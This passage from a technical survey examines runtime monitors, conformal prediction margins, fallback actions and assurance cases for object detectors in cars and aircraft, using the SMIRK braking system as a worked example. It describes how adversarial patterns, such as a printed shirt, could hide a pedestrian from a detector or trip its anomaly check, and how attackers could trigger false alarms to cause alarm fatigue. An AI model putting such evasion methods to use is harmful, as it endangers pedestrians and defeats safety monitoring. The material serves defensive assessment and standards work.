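Other monitors look for images on which the detector is likely to fail. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds on a small YOLOv5 that finds runways. The first checks operating conditions, in this case whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the limits for a normal landing. The second checks whether the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges are within the range of the training images. The third compares the detector's internal features with those recorded during correct detections.

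Without a monitor, the detector made an error on 20.2% of images. The last column below, calculated from the reported results, shows how many errors a system would catch by rejecting the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Errors caught per 100 images | Correct images rejected | Errors caught at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| Image appearance | 4.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
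| Internal features | 4.0 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

Together, the monitors catch about half the errors, which is why Dario and colleagues emphasize that the monitors complement each other. But they reject 41 of every 100 images to do so, and rejecting that many at random would catch nearly as many errors. Only the monitor of internal features was clearly better than chance. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too high for deployment in safety-critical systems.

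The appearance monitor did better at its intended task of rejecting degraded images, though it was crude. With medium blur, it rejected every image, including the 58% on which the detector was still right. With medium frosted-glass distortion, the detector made 39 errors per 100 images, and the monitor caught only 6 of them.

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to predict whether YOLOv8 has missed a person. The monitor compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model unrelated to the detector of the same name. Two small networks convert the two sets of features into vectors of 64 numbers, and the monitor raises an alarm if the directions of the vectors differ by more than a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor would raise an alarm on 5% of the images in which YOLOv8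 had found everyone.

On COCO, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people across all images and 84.5% of those in the images that the monitor accepted. With methods that look only for unfamiliar features, the figure was about 65%, which suggests that unfamiliarity is a poor guide to errors on ordinary photographs. The monitor doesn't find the people YOLOv8 misses. An image counts as unsafe if YOLOv8 misses even one person, so many of the rejected images are probably crowded scenes.

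The gain was much smaller on unfamiliar images. Recall rose from 66.1% to 71.4% in bad weather and from 29.1% to 34.2% on average over six unfamiliar domains, most of them artistic styles such as cartoons and sketches. (The paper's conclusion also gives 85% for new domains, which contradicts its results table.) Zimmermann and colleagues did not test attacks, and they acknowledge that a perturbation designed to fool both models could evade the monitor.

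### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a safety margin to a detector's output, with a statistical guarantee. Engineers first run the finished detector on labelled objects not used for training. For each object, they measure how far the predicted box must grow on every side to cover the true box. With 99 calibration objects and a 10% error target, they sort the margins and take the 90th smallest, say 12 pixels. In service, the system extends every box by 12 pixels on each side.

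If the next object comes from the same source as the 99, its margin is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case 12 pixels are enough. In general, with n calibration objects and an error target α, the right margin is the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, in the sorted list. This proof assumes nothing about the network, so it works for any detector, though a poor one needs wide margins.

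The 90% is an average over all objects. If four-fifths of the objects are cars and one-fifth are pedestrians, the system could cover 95% of the cars but only 70% of the pedestrians and still reach 90%. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) addresses this by calculating separate margins for each class.

*Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to images from French railway lines. It uses a separate margin for each side of the box and divides the 10% error target among the four sides. With 99 objects, this would mean taking the 98th smallest margin for each side. Before the correction, the boxes completely covered 10.6% of the signals that the detector found. Fixed margins in pixels raised this to 92.1%. Margins proportional to the box's size raised it to 89.4% and more than doubled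 the average box area. These figures exclude signals that the detector missed, so the guarantee could still hold if a train passed a red signal that the detector missed.

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) adds margins to predicted boxes so that they contain the whole runway, as the corner-finding stage requires. The target was only 70% of detections, and margins averaging 7 to 12 pixels achieved 74 to 77%. Without margins, the detectors had an mAP of 97 to 98, but the score was about 1 when a box also had to contain the whole runway. Margins raised that score to between 53 and 57. This is a large improvement, but a 70% target allows the system to cut off part of the runway in three out of ten detections.

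*Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies conformal margins to driving scenes and reports that the margins stayed reasonably tight even when the detector got the class wrong.

Missed objects need a different guarantee. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to the confidence threshold and the class label. The underlying method assigns each calibration image a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of its objects that the detector missed. With 99 images and a 10% target, engineers choose the highest threshold at which the losses add up to at most 9. They then assume a loss of 1 for the next image, which brings the total to at most 10 across 100 images, or 10%.

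### How an attacker breaks the guarantee

These guarantees hold only while new data resemble the calibration data. Under attack, only objects whose margins are still at most 12 pixels are covered. If a patch shifts the boxes by 40 pixels, coverage may be close to zero, even though the calculation on the 99 clean objects was correct. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) derives the same collapse in coverage for network traffic monitors. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that an attacker can also make the output useless without breaking the guarantee, by enlarging the set of possible answers. For example, a label set of "person, car, bicycle or sign" may well contain the correct label, but it doesn't help a planner.

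Calibrating on attacked data is a partial remedy. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) showed for image classifiers that a stronger attack during calibration increases coverage under attack, and that coverage stays near the target over a range of attack strengths. But the study used the same one-step gradient attack for calibration and testing, and a real attacker could use a different one. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) instead calculates the worst effect of any perturbation up to a stated size. This method restores a guarantee against small pixel changes but not against a sticker.

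### Slowing down, handing over or stopping

An alarm is useful only if the system can do something safer than carry on. Zimmermann and colleagues mention making a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop, or asking a human operator. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that different alerts may call for different actions.

Slowing down causes the least disruption if the alarm is false. At a comfortable deceleration of 3.4 metres per second squared, a car needs about 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 10 metres from 30 km/h. The lower speed also gives the detector more frames to correct an error. Handing control to a person can help because the attack may not have fooled them, but at 50 km/h the car travels 14 metres for every second they take to understand the situation. Stopping is sensible for a warehouse robot but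 dangerous for a car in the fast lane of a motorway. An aircraft on approach cannot stop, so its fallback is to break off the landing.

The right response also depends on how often the alarm is wrong. Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm on 0.1% of frames. A camera running at 30 frames a second records 108,000 frames an hour, so the monitor would raise 108 false alarms an hour, or about one every 33 seconds. If an attacker hides a pedestrian for one second in every 1,000 hours of driving, and the monitor flags all 30 frames, only about one alarm in 3,600 is correct. Drivers would be unlikely to take such an alarm seriously. The monitor by Zimmermann and colleagues, which has a false-alarm rate of 5%, would raise about 5,400 false alarms an hour if it checked every frame.

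Requiring three alarms in a row reduces false alarms, but successive frames look almost the same, so a shadow that causes one false alarm will often cause the next. The reduction is therefore much smaller than it would be if errors in successive frames were independent, in which case 108 false alarms an hour would fall to about one in 9,000 hours.

### When the attacker wants the alarm

As with DetectorGuard, an attacker may set off the alarm on purpose, for instance to stop a delivery robot and rob it. This only takes an image that looks strange, which is usually easier to produce than one that fools the detector. The appearance monitor of Dario and colleagues rejected every image at the strongest brightness setting, so a bright lamp might trigger a similar monitor. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a more careful attack, which searches for the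 perturbation that maximizes the size of a classifier's set of possible labels. A system that hands over whenever it is uncertain would be an obvious target.

Zimmermann and colleagues name alarm fatigue as a central problem for monitors. An attacker could cause it deliberately to prepare for a later attack, by triggering a surveillance system every night until the guards ignore it or switch it off.

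Raising the alarm threshold makes such tricks harder but lets more real attacks through. Engineers can limit the damage with a proportionate response, such as slowing the vehicle at the first alarm and stopping only if a second sensor confirms it. They also have to assume that an attacker can choose when the alarm sounds, so stopping may not be an acceptable fallback if someone can trigger it on a level crossing, even if it is safe on an average stretch of road.

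## The safety and security case for a deployed system

A company that puts a detector into a car has to combine test scores, proofs and runtime checks into one justification for accepting the remaining risk. This justification is called an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. An assurance case is called a safety case if it covers harm in general and a security case if it covers attackers. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) adds that the argument must be auditable, meaning that an outsider can trace each claim to its evidence.

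The argument starts with a claim about a particular use, for example that an emergency brake is acceptably safe on rural roads in daylight. Engineers divide this into sub-claims they can check, such as "the detector finds at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres", and attach evidence to each, such as a test report. The report supports the sub-claim only if the test images resemble the roads where the car will drive. With detectors, this assumption is often the weak point, even when the measurement is sound. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes a method called Assurance 2.0, in which engineers write out the justification for each step from evidence to sub-claim as a "side claim".

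A certificate of compliance shows that the company did what the standard lists, but not that it addressed hazards the standard omits. A test score shows even less. An AP of 80 becomes evidence of safety only once someone has argued how many missed pedestrians are acceptable for the braking system, and at what distance.

### A brake for one pedestrian on an empty road

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Its safety case is public and complete, which is rare. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built the safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* using AMLAS, a University of York procedure that prescribes 34 documents for a machine-learning component.

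The operating conditions are deliberately easy. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane asphalt road through green fields, in clear daylight with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, standing still or moving in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

SMIRK's radar first detects anything the car will hit within four seconds, which at 70 km/h means within 78 metres. YOLOv5 then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an anomaly check compares the contents of the bounding box with the training images, and a set of rules rejects physically impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. SMIRK brakes at full force only if the detection passes every step.

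Borg and colleagues identified two hazards that can kill, missing a pedestrian and braking for something that is not a pedestrian. The driver can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian, but can do nothing about unnecessary braking, which can cause accidents such as rear-end collisions. The detector therefore has limits on both kinds of error. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model tested it on images of three simulated people who were not in the training data: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker.

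| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of all images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone has too many false positives. The anomaly check solves that problem but also rejects real pedestrians, which breaks the last requirement, that 99% of sequences have at most one miss. This allows 1% of sequences to have more than one miss, and the system has 2.3%. Borg and colleagues count that as a pass because their results table allows 3%. An assessor would have to find out which limit is right, and why.

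More worryingly, 2,546 of the 2,762 correct detections that the anomaly check discarded were of the construction worker. The check compresses and rebuilds the picture of the person, and rejects pictures it rebuilds badly. The training images showed two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the worker's clothing is a likely reason for the rejections. Borg and colleagues discuss the detector's weaker results on distant children but not this disparity.

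They also tested the complete brake in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations to cover every pair of conditions. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked for the cubes, cones and other simple shapes that stood in for harmless objects.

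The paper acknowledges most of its gaps. Nobody has analysed how the argument would apply to a real car. All the pedestrians share one radar signature, and five simple shapes poorly represent everything else on a road. The anomaly check is so unreliable at close range that SMIRK switches it off within 10 metres. The case is still a useful example to follow because readers can find these gaps and dispute them.

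### Adding an attacker

Borg and colleagues gave security a low priority because the safety standard they followed excludes attacks. Suppose an assessor adds the claim that, within SMIRK's operating conditions, the car brakes in time for a pedestrian wearing a shirt with any printed pattern, even one designed with full knowledge of the detector. Full knowledge is realistic because the model is on GitHub. The wearer might want to stage a collision for the insurance money, or might have bought the shirt with no harmful intent.

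One of the original requirements, that the detector shall identify pedestrians "irrespective of their appearance", is already close to this claim. However, the evidence for it comes from eight simulated people in ordinary clothes.

| Sub-claim | Evidence in the published case | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The radar still reports the wearer | Tests with one radar signature for all pedestrians | A test with real clothing (ink should make little difference, but metallic fabric might) |
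| The detector still finds the wearer | Tests on people in ordinary clothes | Any test with an adversarial pattern |
| The anomaly check accepts the wearer | The same tests, in which it often rejected the construction worker | Any test with strongly patterned clothing |
| The detector has no backdoor | The team generated its own images and trained the detector from scratch | A check of the outside software used for training |
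| The driver brakes if SMIRK does not | A judgement in the hazard analysis | A test with drivers |

The most serious gaps are in the second and third sub-claims. If the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 24 metres to stop from 70 km/h. That leaves 2.8 seconds between the radar's first report and the last moment to brake, or 28 images at ten per second. One accepted detection appears to be enough to start braking, so a pattern that works only by fooling YOLOv5 has to hide the wearer in all 28 images. If it had a 90% chance of hiding the wearer in each image, independently of the others, it would succeed in all 28 only 5% of the time. Real misses tend to cluster, so the true figure would probably be higher.

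An attacker can exploit the anomaly check more easily, with a shirt that only has to look strange. SMIRK never reconsiders an object that the check has rejected. If the check rejects the wearer in the first image in which YOLOv5 finds them, the car will not brake, even if the next 27 detections are perfect.

The check prevents unnecessary emergency braking, but it can only cancel braking, so it cannot help a pedestrian whom the detector has missed. Letting the car re-evaluate rejected objects would block the easy attack, but the car would also brake more often for cones and boxes. Separate safety and security cases would not reveal this conflict unless someone examined both hazards together.

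The driver is the best remaining protection because the pattern does not hide the pedestrian from people, but a driverless vehicle lacks this protection.

An adaptive attack would be an easy next step. Researchers could put a simulated pedestrian in a shirt with a pattern optimized against both the detector and the anomaly check, then rerun the 25 scenarios. A single pattern that prevented braking would refute the claim. If every attempt failed, the claim would have some support, but how much would depend on the effort put into the attack.

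### What standards and laws require

Borg and colleagues followed ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but not well enough. The standard includes "reasonably foreseeable misuse" but excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use (ISO, 2022). It therefore covers a roadworker whose reflective jacket defeats the detector, but not someone who wears the same jacket to cause a crash. It is unclear whether it covers a person who buys an adversarial shirt as a fashion item.

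ISO/PAS 8800 extends this standard to AI in road vehicles. ISO (2024) states that AI varies and changes too much for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk, so the document instead gives principles for a project-specific assurance argument. Its scope lists "output insufficiencies", systematic errors and random hardware errors, but doesn't mention attackers. A detector that misses a pedestrian in a patterned shirt has produced an insufficient output whatever the cause, so an assessor could reasonably insist that the argument cover such failures.

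ISO/SAE 21434 is a separate standard for road-vehicle security. According to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026), it recommends a cybersecurity case. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) shows how to structure one. But the standard covers risk management during development, not specific attacks. Both teams can therefore overlook an adversarial shirt, because the safety team leaves attackers to the security engineers, who think mainly of hacked networks. An earlier British document, PAS 11281, was meant to prevent such gaps between safety and security. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes its recommendations for managing security risks that could compromise safety.

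UL 4600 is built around the safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument that a product is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. The standard requires a security plan but leaves the details to other standards. It covers vehicles that are assumed to operate without human supervision (UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, 2023), so it would not apply to a driver aid like SMIRK.

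UN Regulation 155 is binding in countries that apply it. It requires manufacturers to have an approved system for managing cybersecurity and to assess and test the risks to each vehicle type. An annex lists threats, most of which concern networks, software updates and stored data, but it does not name adversarial patterns. The closest entry is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor.

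Article 15 of the EU AI Act explicitly requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples. The draft European standard *prEN 18282* repeats this list and is meant to provide objective criteria for judging whether a measure is adequate. Such criteria would fill a gap, because the Article does not specify an attack strength or success rate.

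However, Article 15 does not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which are covered by their own sectors' laws. Legislators must take the Act's requirements into account when they update those laws. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. In its existing *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, it asks applicants to identify security risks that affect safety, including threats specific to machine learning. NIST's taxonomy describes evasion, poisoning and other attacks in more detail than any of these documents, but it is a reference work and sets no requirements.

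| Document | Status in late 2026 | Adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | First edition, June 2022, due for revision | Excluded as cybersecurity threats |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, December 2024, due for revision | Not named in its scope |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, March 2023 | Left to a security plan |
| EASA guidance | Issue 02, with a third issue and formal specifications proposed | Covered as threats specific to machine learning |
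| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Original dates August 2026 and August 2027, with a proposed delay | Named |
| UN Regulation 155 | In the EU, applies to all new vehicles since July 2024 | Not named |
| NIST taxonomy | 2025 edition, voluntary | Described in detail |

The two dates for Article 15 apply to stand-alone high-risk systems and to AI built into regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The aviation rules are also unfinished. EASA (2026) still described the third issue of its guidance as "proposed" in a paper for a September conference of aviation regulators. ISO moved ISO/PAS 8800 to its revision stage in February 2026, 14 months after publishing it.

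### Who tests from outside

A company that tests its own detector has a reason to stop testing once the results are good. Government research programmes have developed some of the tools for independent tests. GARD, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, funded defences against deception and Armory, a common platform on which evaluators can run the same attacks against defences from different teams. GARD's resources also include APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in real surroundings. TrojAI did similar work for backdoor scanners.

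These programmes test research methods rather than products. A good result on Armory supports a sub-claim about a defence for the attacks and images in the test, but the company still has to show that its own detector behaves the same way in its car. Consumer tests, such as the US insurers' institute's test of pedestrian braking with reflective clothing, measure what whole cars do but don't look for the worst pattern an attacker could print.

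No standard test between these two exists yet. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (2024), from the European telecommunications standards body, includes adversarial attacks among its testing techniques. Gupta and Passerone propose datasets, measures and procedures for assessing vehicle vision, but leave standardized assessment to future research.

Private companies also sell such tests. The OECD's catalogue entry on Advai describes the British firm's tools for testing object detectors in the security industry. The entry is the vendor's own account and contains no measured results. Advai changes images in ways that occur naturally, such as fog, noise and rotation, and also adds perturbations designed to do the most damage. The company acknowledges that its tests do not cover every attack, especially new ones, and that clients must repeat the tests whenever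 the model changes. It also acknowledges that greater resilience may reduce accuracy.

Those are fair warnings, but other statements in the entry go too far. Advai describes adversarial perturbations as a reliable way to assess robustness to natural changes too, but robustness to one does not imply robustness to the other, so a buyer needs separate results for each. The aim of "immunising" a system against sophisticated threats also needs evidence from adaptive attacks, with the attacker's knowledge and success rate stated. Without these results, the entry only describes a type of service, and a safety case could not use it as evidence about a particular detector.

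### Whether an attack needs a probability

Some engineers think existing standards can be extended to cover these threats. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) applies the ISO 21448 process to attacked sensors, even though the standard excludes attacks. A blinded or deceived sensor limits the system's performance, so engineers can use the process to work out which functions fail and redesign them. GlobalPlatform's *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026), a set of slides from an industry association, recommends adapting existing threat analysis, testing and supply-chain management to AI.

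This works well for finding out what an attack would do. But the company must also decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which under ISO 21448 depends partly on how likely a hazardous scenario is. Engineers can estimate how often it rains, but they have no accepted way to estimate how often a pedestrian will wear an adversarial shirt. If one pedestrian in ten million wears one today, the shirts add almost nothing to SMIRK's average miss rate. A popular video showing how to print one could raise that figure to one in ten thousand within weeks, and engineers could not have predicted the increase from records of past traffic.

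A security case is based on what an attacker can do rather than on how often attacks occur. Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers rate the feasibility of each attack path on four levels, from very low to high, then combine this rating with the impact to get a risk value from 1 to 5 (*Automotive Hardware Attacks*, 2026). One way to rate feasibility is to add up scores for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment that the attack requires.

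This gives a clear answer for SMIRK without any crime statistics. The weights are public, an attacker needs only a computer and a printer, and anyone can walk along a road. Designing the shirt takes some skill, but researchers have published the methods. A sensible assessor would rate the attack as highly feasible and its impact as severe, so the company could not dismiss it merely because no such shirt has hurt anyone yet.

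A security target can take the same form. *Global Platform Update on ISO SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025), from the vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA, describes a draft concept called "targeted attack feasibility", the feasibility rating that should remain after the defences are in place. A company could commit to keeping the feasibility of the shirt attack no higher than "low". The concept was expected to appear only in an informative annex, so companies would be free to ignore it.

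The reply succeeds in this respect, since a lack of attack statistics is no reason to leave attackers out of the argument. But feasibility ratings have their own problems when the target is a detector. The standard does not prescribe a method, and *Automotive Hardware Attacks* lists three examples. One of them rates an attack only by whether it comes through a network, from nearby, through local access or through physical access. A shirt in front of a camera fits none of these neatly. An assessor who called it "physical" would probably give it a low rating, although adding up the five scores would give a high one.

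Secrecy is also hard to score. Two of the 30 black-box sign attacks on commercial cars worked every time. Confidential weights should therefore lower the rating only if tests with transferred and query-based attacks support the manufacturer's claim that an attack requires rare knowledge.

The rating can also change while the car stays the same. An attacker needs skill to design a patterned shirt, but almost none once a shop sells it. Under ISO/SAE 21434, a company that retains a risk on the basis of assumptions records its reasons as a cybersecurity claim, which it can then monitor. For the shirt, the company would watch for published attacks and products as well as crashes, and reopen the case when one appears.
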